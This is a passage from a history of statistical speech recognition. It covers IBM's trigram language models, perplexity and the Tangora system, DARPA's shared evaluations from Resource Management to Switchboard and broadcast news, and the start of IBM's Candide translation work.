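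Among the other recognizers he reviewed, Baker found only two that used explicit statistical models to score a match, and IBM researchers had built both. IBM soon hired Baker and his wife Janet, also a speech researcher, and he did the final editing of his thesis there. Although DARPA's contractors mostly built rule-based systems, the agency had paid for part of his thesis research, at one of the two laboratories where the statistical method began.

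### Predicting the next word

At first the group used a language it had invented, so it did not need to estimate a language model. The New Raleigh grammar was a network that produced sentences by choosing at random among permitted words, which meant the researchers knew the exact probability of every sentence. The sentences were grammatical but mostly nonsense, for example "Each distant town disturbed the telephone during the purpose."

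Around 1978 the group turned to sentences that people had actually written. Stan Petrick, one of the linguists on loan, had told his colleagues not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did, according to Jelinek, and the phrase became a standing joke. John Cocke, a computer designer who had served on the 1971 task force, suggested something much simpler: predict each word from the two before it. A sequence of three words is a trigram, and the trigram model approximates the probability of a whole string as follows:

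P(w1, w2, w3, w4, …) ≈ P(w1, w2) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × P(w4 | w2, w3) × …

The program estimates each factor by counting. If "at the" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "at the meeting" 15 times, the estimated probability of "meeting" after "at the" is 0.015.

Such counts help distinguish words that sound the same. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues (1987), in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, give the example "Twenty two people are too many to speak to." The acoustic model cannot tell "two", "too" and "to" apart, but IBM's recognizer used the neighbouring words to choose the right spelling each time. Because it often needed the words that followed, it usually waited to finalize a word until it had tentatively recognized two more, which delayed its output by about two seconds.

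Counting fails for trigrams that do not occur in the training text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, so any collection of text will lack most of them, including many that people will later say. If the model gives one of these a probability of zero, the whole product is zero and the recognizer will make an error, however clearly the person speaks. Pereira found this weakness in Chomsky's argument against statistical models, and IBM's engineers had to deal with it routinely.

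The group's first remedy was linear interpolation, which mixes the trigram frequency with the frequencies of the word pair and the single word:

P(w3 | w1, w2) = λ3 × f(w3 | w1, w2) + λ2 × f(w3 | w2) + λ1 × f(w3)

Here f is a frequency counted in the training text, and the weights λ (lambda) are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose "remind our customers" never occurs in the text, while "customers" makes up 2% of the words that follow "our" and 0.1% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is:

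0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061

The phrase is now improbable but possible, and nearly all of its probability comes from the word pair. The designer has to set the weights on text that wasn't used for counting. Every trigram in the counted text has occurred at least once, so the trigram frequencies would look perfect there and would get all the weight. Slava Katz of IBM later published an improved method that used the trigram count where it was reliable and fell back on shorter sequences elsewhere. It drew on the estimates Good published in 1953.

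Chomsky's point about connections between distant words still applied to trigram models, which the IBM researchers considered crude. Jelinek says they were "sure" that a grammar-based approach would do better. In 1987 they commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of many English sentences, and they hoped to learn a grammar-based model statistically from the results. They also tried using the parts of speech of the preceding words, which did not help, and decision trees, which helped too little to justify the complication. If Jelinek's account is right, the group kept trigrams because the alternatives it tried did not improve on them enough.

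### Measuring how hard the task is

DARPA's contractors had described the difficulty of their tasks by the branching factor. Jelinek called it a "false measure", and his group replaced it with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a recognizer must choose among. For a text of n words:

perplexity = 1 / P(w1, …, wn)^(1/n)

If a model gives every word in the text a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Equivalently, perplexity is 2^H, where H is the average information per word in bits, which Shannon called entropy.

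Perplexity corrects two faults in the branching factor. The first is that the branching factor gives rare and common words equal weight. Suppose 101 words can come next, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other 100 with 0.001 each. The branching factor is 101, but a recognizer could guess the word nine times out of ten, and the perplexity is only about 2.2. The second fault is that the branching factor is an arithmetic mean. If a two-word command allows 1 word in the first position and 99 in the second, the mean is 50, which suggests 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible commands, when there are only 99. Rosenfeld (2000) describes perplexity as a geometric average of the branching, which here is the square root of 99, or about 10, and 10 × 10 gives roughly the right number.

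Rosenfeld also points out that perplexity depends on both the language and the model. A single model's perplexity on different texts shows which are harder for it to predict. Researchers could also compare two language models without running a recognizer, by measuring the perplexity of each on the same text. The model with the lower perplexity was better.

Jelinek conceded that perplexity, like the branching factor, ignores how alike the words sound. Similar-sounding words can make a task harder even when its perplexity is lower. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, an undated summary of later tasks, lists a word error rate of 4% for a task with a perplexity of 60, but 8% for strings of spoken letters and digits, with a perplexity of only 36. Clarkson (1999) also reported that lowering a language model's perplexity reduced recognition errors less than researchers had once thought.

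In his 2009 talk, Jelinek remembered a perplexity of about 7 for New Raleigh and 2 for "Resource Management", a task he said DARPA's contractors had worked on in the 1970s. Papers from the time support the first figure, which IBM gave as 7.27. The second is doubtful, because Pieraccini and Lubensky place Resource Management in DARPA's next speech programme, in the late 1980s. *Performance vs. Perplexity* gives its perplexity as 60, and *Acoustic Modeling for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1989), from Bell Laboratories, mentions about 60 for a 1,000-word task of this kind. A tighter language model would lower the figure, but Jelinek may well have been thinking of one of the 1970s tasks. The lowest published estimate of the branching factor for Carnegie Mellon's document task was 10, and its perplexity could have been well below that. His broader point, that the contractors' tasks were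 easier than their branching factors implied, doesn't depend on the exact number.

### From nonsense sentences to office letters

In the summer of 1978, IBM's system recognized New Raleigh sentences without error. The sentences used a 250-word vocabulary, and native speakers of American English read them aloud in a soundproof room without pausing between words. The group then removed the grammar from the decoding, so the recognizer had no information about which words could follow which. *Recognition results with several experimental acoustic processors* (1979), by Bahl and colleagues, reports that the system then got 8.8% of the words wrong and made at least one mistake in 53% of the sentences. As with Harpy, much of the system's success had come from the grammar's limits on what speakers could say.

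IBM next tested the recognizer on text it had not invented, a collection of patents on lasers. Jelinek (1982) wrote in *Self-Organized Continuous Speech Recognition* that, as far as his group knew, nobody else was trying to recognize continuous natural speech without artificial limits on grammar or an unnaturally small vocabulary. The group still limited the vocabulary to the 1,000 most frequent words in the patents. Its first attempt had a word error rate of 33.1%. *Further results on the recognition of a continuously read natural corpus*, by Bahl and colleagues, reports that improvements had lowered this to 8.9% by 1980.

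The group had promised IBM's management a real-time system with a 5,000-word vocabulary by 1984. To achieve this, it then simplified the problem by requiring users to pause between words, so the system didn't have to find where each word began. In *The development of an experimental discrete dictation recognizer* (1985), Jelinek wrote that the system was intended for writing office memoranda, with a workstation on which users could correct the mistakes. An early report, *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984), put typical accuracy above 94% for words in the vocabulary. It included some experiments with five speakers, who both read aloud and dictated spontaneously.

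The group named the system Tangora, after Albert Tangora, who had typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. By 1987 it ran on a personal computer with added signal processors, and a second version had a vocabulary of 20,000 words. These are the main results, all for speech read aloud:

| Task | Year reported | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Pauses between words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
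| New Raleigh sentences | 1979 | 250 | 7.27 | no | 0% |
| New Raleigh, decoded without the grammar | 1979 | 250 | 250, if every word was equally likely | no | 8.8% |
| Laser patents | 1980 | 1,000 | 24.1 | no | 8.9% |
| Office correspondence, Tangora | 1987 | 5,000 | 160 | yes | 2.9% |
| Office correspondence, Tangora | 1987 | 20,000 | 250 | yes | 5.4% |

The Tangora figures come from Averbuch and colleagues, whose test was careful in some respects. They chose sentences at random from documents written by IBM employees and built the language model without using anything by those writers. But the seven speakers, six men and one woman, all belonged to the research group, and each had first spent about 20 minutes reading a training script to the machine. The researchers also left out every sentence containing a word outside the vocabulary.

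That last condition made a large difference. The 5,000-word vocabulary covered only 92.5% of the words in ordinary IBM business documents. When the researchers gave the smaller system the sentences chosen for the larger one, 6.2% of the words were outside its vocabulary, so it was certain to get them wrong. The error rate rose to 10.2%, more than the missing words and the usual mistakes combined. The researchers thought this was probably because a wrong word made the language model worse at predicting the words near it.

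Harpy's word error rate in 1976 was 3%, almost the same as Tangora's with 5,000 words. Harpy recognized continuous speech, which is harder, but it accepted only a narrow set of questions about documents, while Tangora accepted any sentence made of the words it knew. Perplexity measures the difference in which sentences were allowed but not the added difficulty of continuous speech, so it only partly answered Lea's question about how to compare scores on easy and hard tasks. IBM had also chosen its own sentences and speakers, as DARPA's contractors had.

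### How much linguistics was left

*Speech recognition by statistical methods*, an IBM summary from 1985, contrasts the system with expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and says that all of the IBM system's parameters were estimated directly from data. Historians and IBM's own researchers have sometimes described the method less exactly, as free of linguistic knowledge. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, in a summary of a research project, says that the IBM group turned speech recognition into "a problem of purely statistical data processing".

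The parameters are the numbers in the models, but people still chose the models and wrote the pronunciation dictionary. Linguists supplied the concept of the phone and the observation that neighbouring sounds change it. IBM's mid-1970s system also had rules for how pronunciations vary, with probabilities attached, and the group's later signal processor imitated the ear. The group had dropped the hand-written grammar of English and any attempt to represent meaning.

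IBM's group later replaced the dictionary of phonetic spellings, the part of the system closest to traditional phonetics. Bahl and colleagues objected in 1988 that such spellings depended on expert knowledge, which was "subjective, difficult to extract, and subject to error". They instead built words from about 200 units, each lasting about a hundredth of a second, that the computer had derived from recordings. For each word, the program searched for the sequence of units that best explained several people's pronunciations. In a test on office correspondence, with eight new speakers who paused between words, the word error rate was 3.5% with phonetic spellings and 2.5% with the automatic units.

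The slogan "There's no data like more data" sums up the group's attitude. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, attributes it to Mercer at a 1985 meeting at Arden House, a conference centre in New York State. The Max Planck Institute treats it as the group's mandate from 1972, which seems too early. The slogan fits the work on natural text much better than the work on New Raleigh. The New Raleigh language model needed no text because the researchers already knew the probabilities, whereas each additional page of natural text supplies trigrams that the program would otherwise have to estimate by smoothing.

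Even then, the group used recorded speech sparingly. A new Tangora user read 100 sentences containing only about 700 different words, which was enough to train the acoustic models for all 20,000 words. Text was easier to get because people had already typed it for other reasons, while each new speaker had to make new recordings. In a later paper, *There's No Data Like More Data*, the British speech researcher Moore agreed that systems trained on large collections of speech and text readily outperformed those that relied more on phonetics or linguistics, but he asked in the subtitle, "when will enough be enough?"

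## How did the DARPA evaluations work, and what did they show?

IBM had tested its recognizer on sentences and speakers it chose itself, so its scores gave rival laboratories little reason to change their methods. When DARPA resumed funding speech recognition research in the mid-1980s, its contractors all had to use the same recordings.

The usual account credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that Wayne restarted funding in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation, and that no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time. Liberman, who joined DARPA's language programmes in the same period, gives a similar account and sees the design as an answer to Pierce. A neutral agency would score everyone by an agreed measure, which protected the sponsor against glamour and deceit. The contractors would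 also have to explain their methods to one another when the scores came out, so that others could learn from each attempt.

Documents from the time make Wayne's role less clear. Commander Allen Sears was the programme manager at DARPA's February 1986 workshop, according to Baumann (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, and he still held the post in March 1987. A biographical note in AI Magazine (2020) puts Wayne at DARPA from 1988 to 1992 and again from 2001 to 2005, during a long career in defence and intelligence. Wayne may have influenced the design from another agency, but someone else ran the programme when the first tests took place.

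Sears also described the programme's purpose differently, telling the 1986 workshop that its essence was cooperation. The groups were not to duplicate each other's techniques, and each was to use whatever worked, regardless of who had invented it. Jelinek, whom DARPA had invited from IBM as a guest reviewer, warned that the "not-invented-here syndrome" is hard to break. Sears put David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards in charge of evaluation and data collection. The bureau, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, built no competing product.

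### Earlier tests on shared recordings

George Doddington and Thomas Schalk of Texas Instruments had already provided a model for such a test in 1981, when they published a comparison of seven commercial recognizers. They played each machine the same recordings of 16 people saying 20 words, the ten digits and ten commands such as "start" and "erase". The best machine got 0.2% of the words wrong and the worst 12.6%. Because the recordings were the same, buyers could attribute the difference to the machines. Pallett presented a benchmark based on these recordings at the 1986 workshop.

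In a 1985 paper on how to assess recognizers, Pallett argued that an accuracy figure means little unless the tester also reports the vocabulary, the speakers, the noise and how much training the machine received. He wanted laboratories to use standard recordings and report their results in a standard way. Giving every machine the same task, as Doddington and Schalk had done, avoided Lea's question about comparing scores on hard and easy tasks.

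### One round of testing

DARPA's first common task was Resource Management, in which people read out questions and commands about naval ships. A round of testing went roughly as follows:

1. DARPA and the contractors agreed on the task. BBN wrote 2,800 sentences for it, containing 991 different words.
2. Texas Instruments recorded people reading the sentences, and the laboratories received some of the recordings, with transcripts, as training data and for practice tests.
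3. The standards bureau distributed a scoring program, so that everyone counted errors in the same way.
4. The bureau held back other recordings and chose test sentences from them shortly before each meeting.
5. Each laboratory ran its recognizer on the test sentences, and the bureau's scoring program compared the output with the correct transcripts.
6. The laboratories met at a workshop, where they presented their scores and explained their methods.

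The laboratories had to run each test twice, changing only the grammar. In one run, any word could follow any other. In the other, the recognizer could use a word-pair grammar, which lists the words that may follow each word and had a perplexity of about 60. Comparing the scores showed how much the grammar contributed. DARPA's contractors in the 1970s had found it hard to separate that contribution from other factors.

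*Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA* (Pallett, 1988) shows that the early rounds were less orderly than this outline. In March 1987 BBN tested its system on 100 sentences from four speakers. About a month later, CMU tested its own on 100 different sentences from ten other speakers. For BBN's test, the bureau had usually taken the first 25 sentences on each speaker's tape, although it had called the selection random. People tend to read more carefully at the start of a session than towards the end, so these sentences may have been easier than average.

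For the October 1987 test, the bureau repeated 40 sentences on which BBN had made mistakes in March, intending to measure progress on them, but nobody completed the analysis. The bureau also sent people to speak to the machines in person. These live tests showed that the recognizers could take speech directly from a microphone and answer in about ten times as long as the utterance took. The bureau dropped them in 1988 because they took too much work.

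The June 1988 test was larger and fairer, with 300 sentences from seven men and five women. Systems already adapted to a speaker's voice were now tested on the same recordings as systems meant for any speaker. But eight of the 12 speakers also appeared in data that laboratories might have used for training. Several researchers met that May and agreed on a standard set of 72 training speakers that excluded everyone in the test.

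### How the scoring program counted

Even counting wrong words required rules. BBN's system treated "San Diego" as two words, while the official word list had it as one. CMU's system sometimes printed "CITRUS-1", a label for one pronunciation of "citrus", which a literal comparison would mark wrong. Laboratories therefore had to convert their output to a standard spelling. If a speaker said "isn't" and a system printed "is not", the scoring program counted two errors, a substitution and an insertion, although the meaning was the same.

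The program also underestimated errors when a recognizer produced a lot of nonsense. It chose the alignment between output and transcript with the lowest total penalty, so it could match words by accident. A researcher named Hunt measured this bias by simulating eight-word sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary. For a recognizer that got 96% of the words right, the estimates were almost exact. For a very bad one, the program reported 0.16% of the words as missing, when the true figure was 26.9%, and put insertions at 73.2% instead of 100%. Adding in the substituted words gives a reported word error rate of about 154%, against a true rate of 181%.

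Hunt recommended reporting the percentage of words correct, which stayed accurate in both cases. But that figure ignores insertions, so a machine could print many extra words without lowering its score. The total error rate is a better guide to how much correction a transcript needs, and its bias mattered less as the recognizers improved.

### Phonetic knowledge and statistical models

DARPA had not decided in advance that statistical systems were better. At the 1986 workshop, a CMU team led by Ron Cole described a recognizer built on what people can see in pictures of speech. One program found stretches of speech that might contain a particular kind of sound, such as the burst of a t. The researchers printed a picture of each stretch, sorted the pictures into piles by appearance and worked out which features distinguished the piles. They then wrote programs to measure those features and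 used their knowledge of how the features interact to draw the boundaries between categories on a graphics screen.

The team saw two advantages in this. The system could use every cue a human listener might use, and when it made a mistake, a researcher could look at the picture to understand and correct the error. This was close to the kind of understanding Pierce had demanded.

CMU's recognizer, ANGEL, also used hand-built pronunciation rules. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the March 1987 workshop, describes a dictionary expanded by more than 150 rules. One of them allowed the "i" in "Columbia" to be either a full vowel or a y sound. ANGEL also penalized a match if a sound's length fell outside its normal range, which was 3 to 30 milliseconds for a b and 50 to 250 for an s.

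BBN's BYBLOS took the other approach and used hidden Markov models of phones, as IBM did. BBN had built HWIM, one of the knowledge-based systems of the 1970s, so it had already changed course before DARPA's first common test. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was also using hidden Markov models by 1986, to recognize speech produced in noise and under stress. The papers from the main sites show how the balance shifted:

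| Site | Work presented in 1986–87 | Work presented by 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| BBN | hidden Markov models | hidden Markov models |
| Lincoln Laboratory | hidden Markov models, mostly for isolated words | hidden Markov models for continuous speech |
| CMU | hand-designed phonetic features and pronunciation rules | hidden Markov models |
| SRI | pronunciation dictionaries built by rule | hidden Markov models that included linguistic knowledge |
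| MIT's main campus | models of hearing, and division of speech into phonetic segments | phonetic segments, with statistical classification |

The results Pallett reports for October 1987 varied widely. The best had about 96% of the words correct and a word error rate of 6.5%, counting insertions. A recognizer without a grammar got only 20% of the words correct and inserted so many extra words that its error rate was about 155%. Pallett doesn't name the systems, but only BBN and CMU reported results at that meeting. BYBLOS did far better than 20% without a grammar in its published tests, so the low figure was probably ANGEL's.

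A more direct comparison came from inside CMU. Kai-Fu Lee, a graduate student, built SPHINX, a recognizer that used hidden Markov models and needed no adjustment to a new speaker. In April 1988 CMU reported its results on 150 sentences from 15 speakers, apparently the same people the bureau had chosen in 1987 to test CMU's speaker-independent work. Lee's later description of SPHINX gives a word accuracy of 94% with the word-pair grammar and 71% without a grammar. The grammar alone therefore cannot explain SPHINX's success, though it might explain Harpy's.

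SPHINX differed from ANGEL in more than its use of probabilities. Lee trained it on recordings of about 100 speakers, and he drew on phonetics to build separate models for sounds in different contexts and for short words such as "the", which people often mumble. But a computer could re-estimate every number in SPHINX whenever Lee changed the design, while Cole's team had to study the pictures again.

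The switch to statistical methods was quick. *Speech and Natural Language*, the proceedings of DARPA's October 1989 workshop, contains several papers on hidden Markov models from CMU and none on ANGEL's method. SRI, which had been writing pronunciation rules in 1987, presented its DECIPHER system in 1989. According to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, the team looked for ways to put linguistic knowledge into a hidden Markov model. For example, phonologists proposed alternative pronunciations, and the team used the training data to estimate how probable each one was.

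MIT's researchers resisted the move to statistics longest. They continued to divide speech into segments that each corresponded roughly to a sound, rather than into the equal slices of time that a standard hidden Markov model uses, but they too came to estimate the probabilities from data. The scored tests made it hard to rely on hand-set rules alone, but did not force everyone to use the same model.

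### From ships to telephone calls

Resource Management lasted about five years. Doddington, in *CSR Corpus Development*, credits it and TIMIT, a collection of recordings for basic research on speech sounds, with the first serious advances in recognizing speech from any speaker. But the progress also exposed the task's limits: its language was artificial, its speakers were reading aloud, and a system could get a perfect score without understanding anything. By the early 1990s the best speaker-independent error rate was about 4%, and further gains on such a narrow task were not worth much.

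In October 1989 Wayne, who was by then in charge, set out plans to move from read to spontaneous speech, from a fixed to an expandable vocabulary, and from single sentences to dialogue (Weinstein, 1989, *Summary of Session 9*). In the next task, the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), people planned trips by asking questions of a flight database. Early volunteers thought they were talking to a computer, but hidden staff were typing in what they said. The volunteers hesitated, corrected themselves and used whatever words they liked.

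ATIS revived the scoring of meaning. A system had to return the right flights, and for a time the evaluators counted a wrong answer as twice as bad as no answer. They scored word errors separately, so they could tell whether a mistake arose in recognizing the words or in interpreting them. By 1994 the best word error rate was below 3%, for a vocabulary of nearly 2,000 words.

But spontaneous speech was expensive to collect, because someone had to transcribe every hesitation by hand, and statistical systems needed far more of it than ATIS could supply. Doddington gives this as the main reason for a new collection based on the *Wall Street Journal*. Researchers already had about 50 million words of the newspaper's text, which they could use to estimate language models. Volunteers read passages aloud, so the passage served as the transcript unless the reader made a mistake.

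Janet Baker, who had left IBM with her husband and co-founded Dragon Systems, chaired the design committee. Its members disagreed about whether readers should say punctuation marks aloud. Some wanted them to say "comma" and "period", as people do when dictating a letter. Others thought this was unnatural and would distort the task. The committee had half the pilot recordings made each way. It planned to use mostly read speech for training, because it was cheap, and mostly spontaneous speech for testing, because it was realistic.

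The first trial, in February 1992, included tests limited to a 5,000-word vocabulary and tests with no limit. By November 1993, the best systems had an error rate of about 12% on the larger of the two main tests. A year later, a Cambridge University system reached 7.2% on business news from several newspapers. The speakers were still reading carefully into a good microphone in a quiet room.

Switchboard was much harder. Texas Instruments had paired strangers across the United States and recorded them chatting by telephone about set topics. The speakers mumbled, interrupted each other and abandoned sentences. In the mid-1990s the best systems still got between 40% and 50% of the words wrong. On the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, the best system got about 19% wrong.

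The broadcast news tests, which began in earnest in 1996, used real programmes instead of speech recorded for research. A single programme might include a newsreader, a reporter in a noisy street and a telephone interview, with music in between. In the main test of 1996, the organizers told each site where these changes occurred. From 1997, the recognizers had to detect them automatically. The lowest error rate still fell from about 27% in 1996 to 13.5% in 1998.

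| Task | Type of speech | Vocabulary | Early best word error rate | Later best word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | read commands and questions | 991 words | about 6% for any speaker (SPHINX) | about 4%, early 1990s |
| ATIS | spontaneous questions about flights | nearly 2,000 words | above 10%, 1991 | below 3%, 1994 |
| *Wall Street Journal* and other business news | read newspaper text | 5,000 words to unlimited | about 12%, 1993 | 7.2%, 1994 |
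| Switchboard | telephone conversations | unlimited | 40–50%, mid-1990s | about 19%, 2000 |
| Broadcast news | radio and television | unlimited | about 27%, 1996 | 13.5%, 1998 |

The table's error rates aren't directly comparable across tasks, because 7.2% on newspaper text was a greater achievement than 4% on ships. Some rows also combine the effects of small changes in the test with improvements in the systems. But the error rate fell on every task, usually within a few years, and DARPA then chose a harder one.

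In 1992 Liberman founded the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, with funding from DARPA, to keep these collections permanently. It distributed recordings, transcripts and text to laboratories around the world, so groups without a DARPA contract could train their systems on the same material as the contractors.

### Hub and spoke

As more laboratories joined, they found it harder to agree on one test. Before the February 1992 trial, some members of the coordinating committee wanted no limits on training data, so that each site could perform as well as possible. Others wanted every site to use the same training data, since otherwise nobody would know whether a better score came from a better method. The committee could not agree, so it recommended several sets of conditions, and few of the results could be compared.

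*The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, by Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues, describes a design for evaluating continuous speech recognition. It was first used in November 1993, with 11 research groups. Every group had to take a central test, the hub, and could choose among nine optional tests, the spokes.

The main hub test used recordings of people reading newspaper text aloud, and it had two parts. In one, sites could use any training data and any language model, which showed the best performance they could achieve. In the other, every site had to use the same set of about 62 hours of recordings and the same trigram language model, which Doug Paul of Lincoln Laboratory had estimated from about 35 million words. Because the training data and language model were fixed, differences in scores had to come mainly from the acoustic models and the search. This partly addressed Carlstrom's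 1975 complaint that one could learn little about a system's parts from its total score.

The spokes covered particular difficulties, such as unfamiliar microphones, background noise and speakers whose first language was not American English. For each spoke, a site had to run its system with and without a special technique. In the microphone test, for example, volunteers spoke into a good and a bad microphone at once. A site could then compare its results on the two recordings of the same words, with and without its method of compensating for the bad microphone. Kubala and colleagues warned against comparing different sites' scores on a spoke, because one site might have used a better language model.

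The sites' choice of spokes also showed what researchers preferred to work on. In 1993, no site took the spoke that used articles from the *San Jose Mercury* to test how well systems trained on other text handled an unfamiliar newspaper.

### Telling a better system from a lucky one

When many systems perform similarly, small differences in score could easily be due to chance. Suppose two recognizers process the same 300 sentences. System A gets 20 sentences right that B gets wrong, and B gets 10 right that A gets wrong. They do equally well on the other 270, so those sentences don't show which system is better. If the systems were equally good, each of the 30 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would then occur about 10% of the time, which is too often to conclude that A is better. With twice as many sentences and a split of 40 to 20, the probability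 falls to a little over 1%.

This is McNemar's test, which Larry Gillick and Stephen Cox recommended to speech researchers in 1989 for comparing results of this kind. It treats a sentence with one wrong word the same as a sentence with ten. Counting individual words as coin tosses would not solve the problem, because one misheard word misleads the language model and causes errors in its neighbours. Gillick and Cox therefore proposed dividing the output into segments, separated by stretches that both systems had recognized correctly, so that errors in one segment would be nearly independent of errors in the next. For each segment, the tester subtracts B's errors from A's to get a difference d, and then calculates:

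z = average of d / (standard deviation of d / √number of segments)

A difference that gives a z above about 2 or below about −2 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. NIST adopted the method and published tables showing which pairs of systems differed significantly. A site could therefore rank second without its system being significantly worse than the winner's. Church and Hestness complain that the public rankings now common in machine learning rarely show margins of error.

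The tests could show that system A beat system B on particular speakers reading a particular newspaper. But a typical test in 1993 had only ten speakers, and B might have done better with a different ten.

### Testing every day

Many researchers disliked the programme at first. Liberman recalls the complaint that it was like being in first grade again, being told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. The complaint had some substance, since a professor who had spent years on the acoustics of vowels now had to build a complete recognizer, for a task someone else had chosen, by a fixed date.

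Researchers then began testing their own systems between official rounds, using the scoring program and practice data with correct transcripts. They could change one part of a recognizer, run it overnight and know by morning whether the error rate had gone down. Liberman says people who had objected to two tests a year were soon running their own constantly.

Daily scoring suited statistical systems particularly well. An engineer could try a different number of states or a new smoothing method, retrain automatically and keep whatever lowered the error rate. Anyone refining ANGEL's phonetic features could use the same score, but each change took more human labour. A team that tests hundreds of variations on the same practice data, however, will keep some that worked only by luck. The official rounds limited this risk by using new recordings.

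According to a talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the common tasks began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be very good at spreading technical knowledge. The abstract suggests that their most important effects may have been faster communication and lower barriers to entry. Kubala and colleagues also credit the Resource Management tests with spreading new techniques rapidly through laboratories worldwide.

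Attendance at the workshops supports this. *Overview of the ARPA Human Language Technology Workshop* (Bates, 1993) notes that laboratories without DARPA funding took part. AT&T was prominent among these outsiders in 1989. About 120 people attended that year, compared with about 45 in 1986, though the later meeting also covered written language. IBM, which had worked apart from DARPA's contractors in the 1970s, had a representative on the committee that planned the newspaper tests. DARPA could not have compelled these companies to come, and they came because the workshops let them find out whether their methods were any good.

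### People and machines

None of these scores showed how well a person would have done. In 1997 Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory compared human listeners with the best machines on six collections of recordings. On read business news, machines got 7.2% of the words wrong and people 0.9%. On Resource Management sentences without a grammar, the figures were 17% and 2%, and on Switchboard they were 43% and 4%. Machines often made about ten times as many errors as people, and they fell further behind in noise. The result for sentences without a grammar suggests that people didn't rely only on their knowledge of language, as Pierce had supposed they did, but also heard the sounds better.

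Progress on recognizing conversations slowed in the 2000s, then sped up with neural networks, which are statistical models built from many layers of simple adjustable units. Early successes at the University of Toronto used TIMIT, the speech collection DARPA had commissioned in the 1980s. In 2011 a Microsoft team replaced the part of a hidden Markov model that scores the sound with a deep network. On the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, the new system had a word error rate of 16.1%, compared with 23.6% for a conventional system trained on the same 300 hours of speech. Other laboratories could check the improvement quickly because the data and the scoring method already existed.

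In October 2016 Microsoft announced human parity on the same test, with a word error rate of 5.9% for both its system and professional transcribers. IBM disputed the human figure a few months later. Its own system scored 5.5%, but its transcribers, who worked and checked more carefully, reached 5.1%. The gap was wider on a second set of calls, mostly between relatives and friends, where IBM's system scored 10.3% and its best transcriber 6.8%. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017.

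Parity therefore depended on which people the machine had to match, how hard they tried, and which recordings were used. IBM's researchers pointed out that most of the Switchboard test speakers also appeared in other conversations in the training data, which made the test easier than transcribing new speakers.

Church and Hestness raise a more basic objection, that the word error rate counts reasonable disagreements and blunders equally. Two careful transcribers will disagree about whether a speaker said "and" or "an", and either may be right. A machine with the same error rate may make mistakes that no person would make. Once machines disagree with the transcript about as often as people do, the word error rate cannot show which kind of error they are making.

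Researchers have since moved to wider collections of tests. In July 2025 Canary-Qwen, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, led a public ranking of speech recognizers maintained by the AI company Hugging Face. Its word error rate averaged 5.6% over eight English test sets, ranging from 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks to about 10% on recordings of meetings and of companies' calls with investors. Recognizers in 2025 had lower error rates on meetings than those of 1995 had on two-person conversations, but meetings, like Switchboard before them, still produced several times the error rate of read speech.

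## Why did machine translation follow, and why did it take longer?

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and Robert Mercer spent many of their after-lunch walks at IBM discussing where else their speech methods might work. Jelinek recalled that they soon had two candidates, machine translation and the stock market. The group began work on translation in 1987, two decades after the ALPAC report had turned most American sponsors away from the subject. Its system, Candide, translated French into English with the formula from speech recognition and new letters:

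chosen E = the E that maximizes P(F | E) × P(E)

F is the French sentence and E is any English sentence that might translate it. The formula treats the French as English that has passed through a noisy channel, and the program tries to recover the original English. P(E) is a language model, as before, and P(F | E), the translation model, replaces the acoustic model. According to *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994), the translation model checks that the English words express the ideas in the French, and the language model checks that they form a grammatical sentence.

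The translation model can therefore be poor at word order if the language model is good at it. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) tested whether a language model could order words. They cut up 38 English sentences of ten words or fewer and had a trigram model put the words back in order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and reordered eight more without changing their meaning. The other six were garbage, such as "In our missions research organization has two." The researchers had no doubt that the model would do worse on longer sentences.

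The group chose English as the output language because its members could judge the results. They chose French because it is fairly close to English and because the law requires Canada's parliament to keep its proceedings, known as Hansards, in both languages. None of the researchers spoke French when they started, so four of them took an intensive course in Manhattan. They got about 100 million words of English and the corresponding French from the Canadian government. A program matched the sentences by length and produced about three million pairs, roughly 99% of which were translations of each other.

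### Learning which words go together

A sentence pair doesn't show which French word translates which English one. In "John loves nobody" and "Jean n'aime personne", the word "nobody" corresponds to both "n'" and "personne". Researchers call such a matching a word alignment. Nobody had marked the word alignments in the Hansards, so IBM couldn't estimate its translation probabilities just by counting.

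Brown and colleagues recognized a problem they had already solved in speech, where nobody had marked which stretch of sound belonged to which word. They had used the forward-backward algorithm, a special case of a more general method, expectation-maximization (EM), that also works for word alignments.

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993), in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, set out a series of five models. Model 1, the simplest, ignores word order. Its only adjustable numbers are the probabilities t(f | e) that an English word e produces a French word f. Apart from a factor that depends only on the lengths of the sentences, it gives

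P(F | E) = product over the French words f of [ sum over the English words e of t(f | e) ]

Suppose the training data is only two pairs, "the house" with "la chambre" (the parliamentary chamber) and "the law" with "la loi". The program starts with no information about either language, so it gives each of the three French words a probability of 1/3 as the translation of each English word.

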